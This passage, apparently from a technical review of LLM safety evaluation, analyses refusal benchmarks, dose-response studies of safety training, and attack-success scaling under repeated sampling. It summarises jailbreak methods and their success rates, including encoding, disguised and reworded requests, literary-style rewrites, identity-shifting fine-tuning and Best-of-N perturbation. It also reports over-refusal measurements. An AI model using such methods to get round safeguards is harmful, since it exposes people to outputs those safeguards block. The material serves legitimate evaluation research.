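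Using a single score also affected comparisons between developers. Among OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same estimated overall tendency to refuse, 13 items still showed a difference between the companies. Once the researchers matched models separately within each of the three categories, only one item did. Part of this drop may be an artefact, because the matching uses the same items it is meant to check. Still, a higher HarmBench average doesn't necessarily mean a model has become better at refusing in general. Reporting the three categories separately would be safer in a dose-response study.

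### Whether HarmBench is saturated

Stanford's AIMS Lab publishes the same HELM answers in a database of test results. The lab marks its entries for *SimpleSafetyTests*, *Anthropic Red Team* and *XSTest* as "saturated", which agrees with the audit. However, it also marks the HarmBench requests of Mazeika and colleagues as saturated, although Stewart and colleagues found plenty of variation in the same data.

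The lab doesn't give its rule next to the label, but the two verdicts are compatible if they refer to different groups of models, because a test can separate models across the whole field without separating the best ones. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its top models, by default the best five, are statistically alike and close to the highest score any model has reached. Stewart and colleagues looked at all 81 models, including small and old ones. In their data, open-weight models averaged 0.51 on HarmBench, while Anthropic's averaged 0.89 and OpenAI's 0.87.

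An earlier set of HELM results has the same pattern. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists scores for six models that were current in late 2025:

| Model | SimpleSafetyTests | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.98 | 0.47 |
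| Grok-4 | 0.92 | 0.40 |

HarmBench clearly separates the lower four from the top two. Whether it also separates the top two from each other depends on how one estimates the noise. If all 400 prompts count as independent, the difference of 0.06 is about four standard errors, far more than chance would usually produce. Akhtar and colleagues, however, use the square root of the number of prompts instead of the number itself, so that very large benchmarks don't dominate their comparison. This reduces 400 prompts to 20, which makes the same difference less than one standard error. When they used the full number, only 18 percent of their 60 benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, although the ranking changed little.

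Such a label is therefore a rough guide. A dose-response study compares its own models, trained on different doses, and a dataset that separates the 81 HELM models may not separate those.

### A true tie or a hidden difference

When two models get the same score, they may be alike, or the test may be unable to show how they differ. Zhang and colleagues faced this problem with four open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each model 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics, first in plain text and then in encoded forms that changed how the characters were written. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model refused.

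| Model | Plain, harmful | First encoding, harmful | First encoding, harmless | Second encoding, harmful | Second encoding, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 92 | 99 | 99 | 59 | 41 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 92 | 91 | 30 | 86 | 9 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95 | 93 | 48 | 44 | 6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 38 | 91 | 63 | 100 | 100 |

Mistral refused plain harmful requests far less often than the other three models. Under the first encoding, all four refused between 91 and 99 percent of requests. To test whether chance could explain the remaining 8-point spread, Zhang and colleagues simulated four identical models answering the same 100 prompts. The simulated models usually differed by about 4 points and only rarely by 8, so the real models were still slightly different.

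The first encoding could have made the models' tendencies to refuse nearly equal, which the researchers call equalisation. Or the tendencies could still differ a lot but all be strong enough that the scores bunch near the top, which is called saturation. Zhang and colleagues conclude that both explanations fit the results and that 100 prompts are too few to tell them apart.

The models did not behave alike on the harmless requests. Llama refused 99 percent of the encoded harmless requests, so its 99 percent refusal rate on harmful ones is no evidence that it could tell the two apart. Qwen refused only 30 percent of the harmless ones. Mistral got a perfect score under the second encoding even though it couldn't read the text at all. The equal scores therefore had different causes, although these results don't settle whether the models were equally inclined to refuse harmful requests.

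Similar refusal rates on plain harmful requests can hide differences between models. Llama, Qwen and Tülu were within three percentage points of each other on plain requests, but under the second encoding, which all three could read, they refused 59, 86 and 44 percent, respectively. The models come from different developers, so we can't attribute this result to the amount of safety training each received.

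A direct refusal test can also miss most of what changes between stages of one model's training. Tülu 3 has public checkpoints from three stages, all built on the same base model. Refusal of plain harmful requests went from 100 percent after the first stage to 96 percent after the last, which looks like no improvement or a slight decline. Over the same stages, refusal of plain harmless requests dropped from 45 to 16 percent. Zhang and colleagues point out that the later training data was partly designed to reduce needless refusals.

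When each user asks one harmful question once, A and B's rates of harmful answers differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, which may not matter for many purposes. But one model takes a hundred times as many samples on average to give a harmful answer as the other, and this matters once somebody can try repeatedly.

### What more prompts and harder prompts can fix

Enough extra prompts would separate A from B. In 3,000 independent trials, A would show at least one failure 95 percent of the time and B only 3 percent. Smaller differences take many more prompts to detect. By Kaur's method, a drop from 0.1 to 0.05 percent takes about 37,000 per model. False alarms are easier to handle, because people can read every flagged answer when there are only a few dozen, but they would still miss harmful answers that the judge hadn't flagged.

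Large test sets also tend to contain many versions of the same request, and these are not independent. Kaur uses a standard correction. If prompts come in groups of m, and verdicts within a group have correlation ρ, the effective number of prompts is roughly

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If prompts come in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 1,000 prompts carry about as much information as 290 independent ones. Sampling several answers to each prompt creates the same kind of grouping. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful output on 4 of 328 prompts, with five answers sampled for each. The card counted prompts rather than answers, so readers can't work out what share of the 1,640 answers was harmful.

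Harder prompts are more efficient because they bring P back towards the middle of the curve, where each verdict gives more information. Guan and colleagues did this by measuring their doses under an attack that succeeded against the untreated model about 35 percent of the time. The main risk is that harder prompts measure something else. In the HELM data, the tendencies to refuse plain requests and to refuse requests with a supporting passage correlated at 0.785, which is high but still allows models to differ on one and not the other. Zhang and colleagues meant their first encoding to be harder, but it increased refusals because some models refused almost anything written that way.

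A high success rate alone doesn't make a set of prompts useful. Kaur compares two invented attack campaigns. The first succeeds against 90 percent of risky models and 10 percent of acceptable ones, and a single failure gives about as much evidence as 4,400 clean answers on a passive benchmark for a rare harm. The second succeeds against 90 percent of both, so a failure gives no evidence. Developers choosing harder prompts for a dose-response study should therefore look for prompts on which low-dose and high-dose models differ.

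### What graded scores and refusal probabilities can fix

Another option is to keep the same prompts but grade each answer on a scale. A graded score can distinguish a vague hint from full instructions, and Meta used one to track the most unsafe answers in its Llama 2 experiment. But grades can't distinguish one flat refusal from another. On 300 prompts, A and B would both give flat refusals almost every time, and nearly all of these would get the best grade.

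Grading helps more if partial failures are common. Kaur notes that a stricter judge, which also flags borderline answers, raises the rate being measured and can make it high enough to detect with a test of practical size. If A gave borderline answers 2 percent of the time, 150 prompts would reveal at least one with 95 percent probability. The tester would then have to assume that borderline and seriously harmful answers fall together as the dose rises. That may be false if, for instance, training teaches a model to leave out polite hints but doesn't affect the rare answers that give full instructions. Analysing grades also takes more data. Stewart and colleagues kept to pass or fail partly because a graded statistical model has extra thresholds to estimate for every item, and they had data from only 81 language models.

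Anyone with access to a model's token probabilities can avoid waiting for rare events. Instead of sampling answers, the tester adds up the probabilities of all the openings that count as a refusal, calls the total q, and calculates the log-odds:

log-odds = ln[q / (1 − q)]

If a harmful opening were the only way to fail, this would be about 6.9 for A and 11.5 for B on every prompt. A handful of prompts would be enough to show the difference, with no sampling noise and no need for a judge, and greedy decoding would no longer hide it.

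The average log-odds can hide a weak result on a single prompt. A model could have B's log-odds on 299 prompts and log-odds of zero, an even chance of a harmful answer, on the last one. Its average would be 11.47, almost the same as B's, but that one prompt would raise its expected rate of harmful answers to 0.17 percent, higher than A's. Testers should therefore report the lowest values as well as the average.

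More seriously, this measure covers only the opening of a response. Qi and colleagues (2024) found that safety training changes the first few tokens most, so the log-odds could keep rising with dose while the model remained just as likely to continue a harmful answer once it had started one. A steady rise would then show that training still has an effect, but not that refusal has become harder to break. The measure also fails to detect models that apologise and then comply, and it doesn't suit reasoning models. For many closed models, outsiders can't get the necessary probabilities.

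### Where the direct test works well

None of this matters much when the failure rate is high. If a model answers 5 percent of harmful requests, 59 independent prompts have a 95 percent chance of revealing at least one failure. At 20 percent, 14 prompts are enough. The direct test can therefore detect missing or broken safety training with few prompts.

Such failures happen, and a few dozen plain requests would have detected the one that Yong and Bach caused by training a model on harmless problems. A direct test is worth running after every round of fine-tuning, with sampled answers, some harmless prompts to catch blanket refusal, and a model without safety training as a control. A low score is a good reason to stop and fix the training. If the score is near the ceiling, the tester needs a different measure to find out how much further the training went.

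## Do models that tie on direct refusal differ on other tests?

Models that tie on a direct refusal test can refuse at different rates after someone fine-tunes them or rewords the requests. Perin and colleagues come closest to demonstrating this directly with different amounts of safety data. They trained copies of Llama-2-7B on four different amounts and tested each copy before and after unrelated training.

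### Four doses and a mathematics course

The safety data came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of human preferences between pairs of answers. Perin and colleagues trained each copy on 22,500, 32,800, 45,000 or 65,600 pairs, then fine-tuned it on GSM8K, a set of harmless school mathematics problems. They tested each copy on the same 100 AdvBench requests before and after this fine-tuning.

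| Preference pairs | ASR before the mathematics | ASR after the mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 22,500 | 0% | 53% |
| 32,800 | 0% | 32% |
| 45,000 | 1% | 36% |
| 65,600 | 0% | 15% |

Before the mathematics, the four copies differed by at most one harmful answer. Afterwards, the smallest-dose copy gave harmful answers to more than three times as many requests as the largest-dose copy. The 45,000-pair copy gave four more harmful answers in 100 than the 32,800-pair copy, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

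The models tie partly because a perfect direct score takes very little change to the weights. Perin and colleagues split the change made by safety training into separate directions, ranked them by size, and kept only the largest few. Six directions were enough to bring the largest-dose copy to an ASR of zero, and three were enough for the other models they tried.

They also mapped how ASR changes as the weights move away from their trained values. The largest-dose copy had a low ASR only within a narrow range of weights, and harmless fine-tuning could move it far enough to raise its ASR. A direct test measures ASR only at the model's current weights, so it doesn't measure how far they can move before ASR rises.

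That distance is hard to measure from the weights. Perin and colleagues calculated how concentrated the weight change was in its 100 main directions. After the mathematics training, this index rose steadily with dose, from 0.30 to 0.37. Before the mathematics training, when a prediction would have been useful, it was 0.64, 0.63, 0.67 and 0.61, with no clear trend.

### How far the result holds

The exact numbers are uncertain because Perin and colleagues report them inconsistently. For the smallest dose, they give 53 percent in one table, 47 percent in another and 33 percent in the main text. For the largest dose, they give both 15 and 11 percent. They used GPT-4o mini as the judge, and its verdicts can vary between runs, but this seems unlikely to explain a difference of 20 points.

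Even in the least favourable pairing, 33 against 15 percent, the gap is about three standard errors if the 100 prompts are independent. They probably aren't, because *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) found that over 45 percent of AdvBench prompts are near-copies of others in the set. If the 100 prompts carry as much information as 50 independent ones, the gap shrinks to about two standard errors.

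Chance in the fine-tuning also affects the results, and Perin and colleagues ran the mathematics fine-tuning once per dose. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compares five models fine-tuned in much the same way on Alpaca, the set of general instructions, and reports that their harmfulness scores varied. The settings matter too. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kwak, Alssum and colleagues (2025) started with a procedure that left 16 percent of answers unsafe and lowered that figure by choosing a better learning rate, batch size and number of steps. The gaps in the Llama experiment are therefore specific to one course of fine-tuning on mathematics.

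Among the four copies, those given more safety examples also trained for more steps. And because Perin and colleagues started from a model with no chat training, the model had to learn from the preference data to be helpful as well as safe. On a scale from 1 to 5, the smallest-dose copy scored 1.36 for helpfulness and the largest-dose copy scored 2.08. Some of the smallest-dose copy's harmless answers may have been too poor to count as harmful.

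These caveats make it harder to say that the extra safety examples caused the difference, but they don't affect the conclusion that models with equal direct refusal scores can differ greatly on other tests.

Perin and colleagues also tried two other kinds of fine-tuning and a second model, Mistral-7B. The table gives the ASR for each combination, using their second set of figures for the mathematics.

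| Fine-tuning data | Llama, 22,500 pairs | Llama, 65,600 pairs | Mistral, 22,500 pairs | Mistral, 65,600 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GSM8K mathematics | 47% | 11% | 12% | 22% |
| Alpaca instructions | 69% | 32% | 80% | 69% |
| Identity shifting | 69.3% | 84.3% | 48.3% | 36.6% |

Identity shifting uses ten examples to train a model to adopt an obedient persona. For Llama, it reversed the order, with the larger dose doing worse. The three runs gave 65, 65 and 78 percent for the smaller dose and 85, 78 and 90 percent for the larger, so the reversal is probably not just noise. Safety training that holds up better under harmless fine-tuning may still be easier to undo on purpose.

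The Mistral results are mixed. The larger dose did worse after the mathematics and better in the other two rows, but its three identity-shifting runs gave 68, 0 and 42 percent, so their average is nearly meaningless. Across both models, the larger dose did better in four of six comparisons, which is weak support for a general rule, although its two advantages for Llama are large.

### A second dose experiment

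Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, ran a similar experiment with better control over general ability. They trained every copy of Llama-2-7B on the same 52,000 ordinary conversations, plus 0, 1,000, 5,000 or about 7,700 safety examples. The copies scored about the same for usefulness, between 6.7 and 7.3. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers before and after further fine-tuning. For the copies with 1,000 and 5,000 safety examples, it shows results for examples chosen at random. SAMSum is a set of chat conversations with summaries.

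| Safety examples | Before | After Alpaca | After SAMSum | After 100 harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.3 | 55.3 | 55.7 | 75.3 |
| 1,000 | 21.7 | 56.3 | 48.7 | 76.3 |
| 5,000 | 6.7 | 41.3 | 36.7 | 66.7 |
| 7,700 | 3.3 | 32.3 | 29.7 | 64.0 |

The copies with the two largest doses of safety examples began 3 points apart, and the gap grew to 9 points after fine-tuning on Alpaca and 7 after SAMSum. This is consistent with the Llama result of Perin and colleagues, although these copies weren't tied at the ceiling. They also differed much less in helpfulness, so helpfulness is less likely to explain the gap. The copy with 1,000 safety examples had looked much safer than the copy with none before fine-tuning, but Alpaca eliminated its entire advantage.

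After training on 100 harmful examples, the differences between doses had nearly disappeared. A single measurement at the end of such training may come too late to detect a difference, which is one reason to record the number of training steps needed to reach a threshold instead.

Depth can also vary between models trained on the same number of safety examples. Hsiung and colleagues trained one copy of a model on 5,000 safety examples chosen for their similarity to Alpaca, and another on 5,000 chosen for being unlike it. The copies initially gave harmful answers 7.0 and 6.7 percent of the time. After training on Alpaca, the rates rose to 44.7 and 39.7 percent. When the researchers mixed a few safety examples into the Alpaca data, the rates were 27.7 and 17.3 percent, a wider gap. They argue that safety training is more fragile when later data resembles it. With 1,000 safety examples, however,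 a copy trained on a random selection gave more harmful answers after Alpaca than either of the others, so similarity can't be the only factor.

Perin and colleagues changed depth without new data. Their method, low-rank extrapolation (LoX), moves the weights further along the few main directions of the safety training. In the largest-dose Llama copy, this kept the direct ASR low and reduced the ASR from 11 to 0 percent after fine-tuning on mathematics and from 32 to 9 percent after Alpaca. But helpfulness fell from 2.08 to 1.79, and some refusals shrank to a bare "No". In the smallest-dose copy, LoX helped against harmless fine-tuning but raised the ASR from 69.3 to 81.3 percent after identity shifting.

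### Plain and disguised requests

Models trained on different kinds of safety data can differ even without further fine-tuning. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) describes a large experiment of this sort. It collected tricks that real users had tried on chatbots and combined them to disguise plain harmful requests. Its dataset, WildJailbreak, has four parts: plain harmful requests, plain harmless ones, disguised harmful ones, and harmless ones that look like disguised attacks.

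They trained Llama-2-7B on general instruction data, with the refusals removed, combined with different parts of WildJailbreak. They then tested the models on plain requests from HarmBench and disguised requests from a held-out part of WildJailbreak.

| Safety data | ASR, plain requests | ASR, disguised requests | Refusal of harmless disguised requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
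| Plain, harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Disguised, harmful and harmless | 20.8% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Disguised, harmful only | 32.1% | 1.0% | 54.8% |
| All four parts | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% |

Anyone choosing by the direct test would pick the model trained only on plain safety data, which had the best direct score of all the versions but gave harmful answers to more than half of the disguised requests. The model with all four parts scored slightly worse on the direct test and almost never failed on disguised requests.

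However, the direct refusal results are close enough to count as a tie. HarmBench supplied 159 plain requests, so 1.9 percent is three harmful answers and 3.1 percent is five.

The size of the hidden difference depends partly on the test. The disguised requests came from the same process as the training data, which favours the model trained on such requests. On DAN, a set of jailbreaks that people wrote independently, the gap was smaller but still large, with rates of 43.7 percent for the model trained on plain data only and 14.0 percent for the model trained on all four parts.

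A test of disguised requests can't replace the direct test either, because a model can do well on harder prompts and still do poorly on easier ones. The model whose safety data contained only disguised requests resisted nearly all the disguised requests in the test but answered a fifth of the plain ones.

The same researchers also varied the amount of safety data, from 2,000 to 60,000 examples, on top of 150,000 general ones. They scored each model by averaging its rate of safe responses to harmful requests and its rate of helpful responses to harmless ones. The first 2,000 examples improved scores greatly, but the models needed up to 60,000, including both plain and disguised requests, to pass 95 percent. Bianchi and colleagues had stopped at 2,000, about where scores on a direct test stop changing, though scores on a test that includes disguised requests could still rise a good deal.

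### When overt wording triggers the refusal

A model trained only on direct harmful requests may learn to react to alarming words rather than to what the user wants. Golchin and Wetter argue that a model can score well on the standard prompt lists this way. Many AdvBench prompts express a criminal purpose in words a real criminal would be unlikely to use. They had GPT-5.1 rewrite the requests in neutral language, keeping the purpose and details, and tested ten models on both versions.

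| Prompt list | Mean ASR, original wording | Mean ASR, neutral wording |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 3.86% | 87.54% |
| HarmBench | 10.55% | 79.10% |
| StrongREJECT | 3.54% | 88.06% |

They first removed near-duplicates, which left 207 of the 520 AdvBench prompts, so repetition doesn't explain the result. StrongREJECT is a useful check because they designed the rewriting with only the other two lists in mind.

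Removing certain words may not have caused the whole increase, because the rewriting also disguised some requests by moving them out of their real-world setting. GPT-5.1 both rewrote the prompts and judged the answers, and it had to assess whether advice about an invented setting would work in the real world. Golchin and Wetter counted an answer only if it was both unsafe and practical, which helps avoid counting useless answers but still depends on GPT-5.1's assessment of what would work.

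Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (*Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, 2026) changed the style of requests instead. They took harmful prompts from a public industry benchmark, used a language model to rewrite them in five literary or scholarly styles, and tested 31 models that were current in spring 2026. The original prompts had an ASR of 3.84 percent. The rewritten prompts had an ASR of 55.14 percent, ranging from 37 percent for the weakest style to 65 percent for the strongest. The researchers give an overall figure of 55.75 percent.

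Three language models judged these answers by majority vote. They received the answer but not the request, with instructions to choose "unsafe" when in doubt. This may have inflated the rate for long, abstract answers to scholarly prompts. But the same judges found few harmful answers to the original prompts, and cautious judging alone is unlikely to explain a rise of 50 points.

### A hidden difference or a shared weakness

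The direct test misses a difference between models only if models that tie on it have different ASRs on a harder test. A large rise in the average ASR isn't enough to show this. If every model goes from 0 to 90 percent, they share a weakness, and the harder test ranks them no better than the direct one did.

Golchin and Wetter mostly found a weakness that the models share. On AdvBench, all ten models ended with harmful answer rates between 80 and 96 percent, including some that had started at zero. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash tied on the original prompts and then differed, but which one did worse seems to depend on the prompts. On AdvBench, both started at zero, and GPT-4o rose to 81 percent and Gemini to 96. On HarmBench, both started at 0.5 percent, and GPT-4o rose to 89 percent and Gemini to 83.

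Galisai and colleagues found that nearly every model did much worse on rewritten prompts, but the ASR ranged from 9.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81.0 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. The increases they report imply that, on the original prompts, Anthropic's three models together had an ASR of about 3 percent and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 about 2 percent, so a direct test would have given the two developers similar scores. On the rewritten prompts, the figures were 17 percent for Anthropic and 74 percent for Moonshot.

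The gap between developers may have causes other than the amount of safety training. Even the randomness of pretraining can change which attacks work. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) built 150 small models and measured how often each one failed to refuse each prompt in a shared set of jailbreaks. When two models came from the same pretraining run and differed only in their post-training random seed, these rates correlated at 0.984. When the pretraining seed differed as well, the correlation dropped to 0.811, even with the same data and safety training. The most effective of 91 attack templates on one model was also the most effective on the other in 67 percent of pairs that differed only in post-training seed, but in only 27 percent of pairs with different pretraining seeds.

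This is a reason to start every dose in a dose-response study from the same pretrained weights, as Perin and colleagues did with Llama. It is also a reason to repeat such studies on several pretrained models, since a pattern found on one may not hold on others.

In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) tested four open-weight models on the 100 harmful JailbreakBench requests. With greedy decoding, all four had an attack success rate of zero. The researchers then explored up to two of the most likely tokens at each of eight steps and added up the probabilities of the openings that a judge considered harmful. This total averaged 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.004 for the two Qwen models and 0.211 for Mistral-7B.

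Eight tokens can show that a model has begun to comply, but not that it would finish a harmful answer. Mistral's zero is also surprising, because Zhang and colleagues found that the same version refused only 38 of 100 plain harmful requests. The two teams may have used different prompts or standards, so the tie on direct refusal is less certain than it looks.

Kapoor and colleagues then applied 18 fixed jailbreak templates to 30 of the requests and sampled 100 answers for each combination. They counted the attack on a request as successful if any of its 1,800 answers was harmful. Llama's ASR was 76.7 percent, but Mistral and both Qwen models reached 100 percent, so three of the four models that had tied at the bottom of the scale now tied at the top. With that many samples, even a model that gave a harmful answer once in every 200 samples would almost certainly have scored 100 percent too.

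## What does attack success show when the number of attempts is varied?

Most of the models that Kapoor and colleagues compared tied when tested with one greedy answer per request, and tied again with 1,800 samples. To look for the range where models differ, a tester can record ASR@N, the share of requests that yield a harmful answer within N attempts, for every N in between.

### One prompt and N attempts

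Suppose each attempt on a prompt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)ᴺ, so

ASR@N = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

For models A and B, which give harmful answers with probability 0.001 and 0.00001 on every prompt, the formula gives these values:

| Attempts per prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
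| 1,000 | 63% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | over 99.9% |

The two models are almost tied at one attempt and again at a million, but at 1,000 attempts they are 62 points apart.

Repeating a request can be enough to raise attack success on a real model above zero. Nguyen and colleagues gave 50 AdvBench requests to the chat version of Llama-2-7B without changing the wording. When they made each request once, no answer counted as harmful. They then sampled 100 answers to each request at a temperature of 0.8, the default in their software. A strict judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests, and an informal check by hand found one for about 42 percent.

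In *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026) repeatedly sampled Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's responses to unchanged requests from four benchmarks. The attack success rate (ASR) rose with the number of attempts (N) on all four. ASR also rose with temperature when N was fixed at 64.

### Why the spread across prompts matters

Real prompts don't all have the same p. ASR@N for a list of prompts is the average of 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, so it depends on how p is distributed as well as on its mean. The three invented lists below all have a mean p of 0.01.

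| How p varies across the list | ASR@1 | ASR@100 | ASR@10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p is 0.01 for every prompt | 1% | 63% | 100% |
| p follows a Beta distribution (α = 0.5, β = 49.5) | 1% | 43% | 93% |
| One prompt in 100 always fails, the rest never do | 1% | 1% | 1% |

For a given mean success rate per attempt, any variation in that rate between prompts lowers ASR@N when N is above 1, because more of the successes are repeats on prompts where an attack has already succeeded.

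The same is true of improvements. Safety training could halve ASR@1 by fixing half of the prompts that always fail, or by halving p on every prompt. Fixing half of the failing prompts in the last list would also halve ASR@100, but halving p in the top list would only reduce it from 63 to 39 percent.

The middle row uses a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1), and a smaller α puts more prompts close to zero. The share of prompts that survive all N attempts is the average of (1 − p)ᴺ over this distribution:

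1 − ASR@N = B(α, β + N) / B(α, β) ≈ C × N^(−α)

Here B is the Beta function, which makes the density integrate to 1, and C is a constant that depends on α and β. The approximation holds for large N. The power of N arises because the prompts on which all N attempts fail mostly have p below about 1/N. Near zero, the density is roughly proportional to p^(α−1), so the area under it between 0 and 1/N is roughly proportional to N^(−α).

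The surviving share follows a power law, so multiplying N by 100 always divides it by the same factor, which is 10 when α is 0.5. In the example, 7 percent of prompts survive 10,000 attempts and 0.7 percent survive a million.

### Best-of-N

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) measured such curves for leading models of the time. They took 159 plain HarmBench requests, randomly changed the spelling and capitalization before each attempt, and repeated each request until an attempt succeeded or they reached 10,000 attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 0.6 percent of the requests when asked once in the original wording. With the random changes, its ASR was 41 percent after 100 attempts and 78 percent after 10,000. Gemini 1.5 Pro's ASR rose from 0 percent with one unaltered attempt to 50 percent after 10,000 altered ones.

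Much of this came from altering the wording. With 500 attempts, altered requests succeeded 3.5 times as often as unaltered ones on Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 22 times as often on GPT-4o. Best-of-N results therefore mix two kinds of depth, resistance to resampling and resistance to rewording. Chance still mattered, since resending a successful altered prompt gave a harmful answer only about 20 percent of the time.

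Hughes and colleagues found that their curves roughly followed

−log(ASR@N) = a × N^(−b)

When ASR@N is close to 1, the left side nearly equals the surviving share, so the equation is the same power law as before, with b in place of α. Curves fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the text results at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. The predictions were too low for the models that ended with the highest ASR.

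*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) points out that the attempts weren't strictly independent. Hughes and colleagues drew them in batches of 60 and stopped at the first success, so estimates of the exponent need a correction.

### The dispute over the shape of the curve

Large budgets are expensive, so researchers would like to predict them from small ones. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, do this with a method called SABER. They make n attempts on each prompt, find the Beta distribution that best explains the number of successes, and extend the curve from the last measured point:

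predicted ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

If 40 percent of prompts survive 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about 20 percent should survive 1,000.

Across twelve combinations of attack, model and judge, predictions of attack success at 1,000 attempts per prompt, based on 100 attempts, were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which puts each prompt's observed success rate p into 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, was off by 12.04 points. Its predictions are too low because it assumes that if an attack never succeeds on a prompt in 100 attempts, it could never succeed.

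In Feng and colleagues' formula, risk grows slowly when α is small, because a small α means that many prompts are close to unbreakable. In one passage, however, they write that a small α makes risk grow rapidly.

The Beta distribution doesn't fit every attack. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports an attack that succeeded on almost every attempt for some prompts, rarely for others, and never in 100 attempts for many. Allowing for a separate group of prompts with p = 0 improved the fit, but a single Beta distribution still couldn't describe the rest.

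Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, rejects the fixed power law altogether. Biroli's trap model, which comes from the physics of glass, treats a harmful answer as an escape over a barrier. If a prompt has barrier E, each attempt succeeds with probability

p = e^(−E)

Across prompts, E roughly follows a bell curve. This gives fewer prompts with extremely small p than a Beta distribution would, so the exponent keeps rising as N grows. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the measured exponent rose from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.89 at 3,000, whereas a power law would keep it constant. In predictions for up to 10,000 attempts based on data from at most 100, the trap model's estimate of the surviving share was typically off by a factor of about 1.2, and the Beta method's by about 1.9.

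These results conflict less than they seem to. Feng and colleagues mainly extended their curves tenfold, whereas Biroli tested hundredfold extensions. On a smaller Qwen model, the two methods were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. Biroli also used different attacks, mostly adding random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model. A Beta forecast seems good enough for a tenfold extension, but a fitted exponent shouldn't be treated as a fixed property of a model.

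Papers also disagree about what happens at very large N. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, prove that if even the safest prompts keep some minimum chance m of a harmful answer, the surviving share eventually falls in proportion to N^(−ν) × (1 − m)ᴺ, where ν is a constant. The proof needs a mild assumption about how prompts' chances are spread near that minimum. The second factor is exponential and soon dominates. They observed this faster fall in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct under an optimised attack, while a stronger OpenAI model stayed close to a power law.

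Biroli attributes the crossover to short prompt lists. Every finite list has a hardest prompt, and once all the others have failed, the curve follows that prompt's (1 − p)ᴺ, which falls exponentially whatever the model is like. When Biroli drew random subsets from a list of 400 prompts, the crossover came later in larger subsets, as this explanation predicts.

That is good evidence about Biroli's data, but it doesn't rule out the mechanism that Halder and colleagues describe, since a strong enough attack could raise p on every prompt. If someone repeated their experiment with a much longer list and the crossover stayed at the same N, a short list couldn't be the cause.

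### Base and instruction-tuned models

None of these studies varied the amount of safety training, but Biroli came close by comparing the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B under noise of the same strength. The first two rows below are Biroli's fitted values, and the others follow from p = e^(−E).

| | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Mean barrier | 0.72 | 4.40 |
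| Spread (standard deviation) | 0.32 | 1.76 |
| p for a prompt with the mean barrier | 49% | 1.2% |
| p for a prompt one standard deviation easier | 67% | 7% |
| p for a prompt one standard deviation harder | 35% | 0.2% |

Instruction tuning made the prompts much harder to break on average, and it also made their difficulty vary more. If two models have the same mean barrier, the one whose barriers vary more has more prompts that break almost at once and more that withstand thousands of attempts. It will look worse at small N and better at large N, so the two models' attack success curves can cross.

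Instruction tuning includes much more than safety training, so the table doesn't show the effect of a given amount of safety training. The barriers also depend on the strength of the attack. The mean barrier for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct fell from 6.77 to 3.41 when Biroli increased the noise by about 60 percent.

To compare models, Biroli recommends adjusting the noise for each one until their median success rates are similar. Biroli's own target was 1 to 5 percent. In a dose-response study, this adjustment would cancel much of the difference the experimenter wants to measure, so it makes more sense to use one noise level for every dose.

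### False alarms add up

Judge errors accumulate with N, as real failures do. If a judge wrongly flags 1 percent of safe answers, and the errors are independent, 63 percent of prompts that get only safe answers will have at least one false alarm in 100 attempts. In the resampling experiment with Llama-2-7B, ASR@100 was 100 percent under the keyword judge, twice the figure under the strict judge. Some of the answers the keyword judge counted as successes were incoherent.

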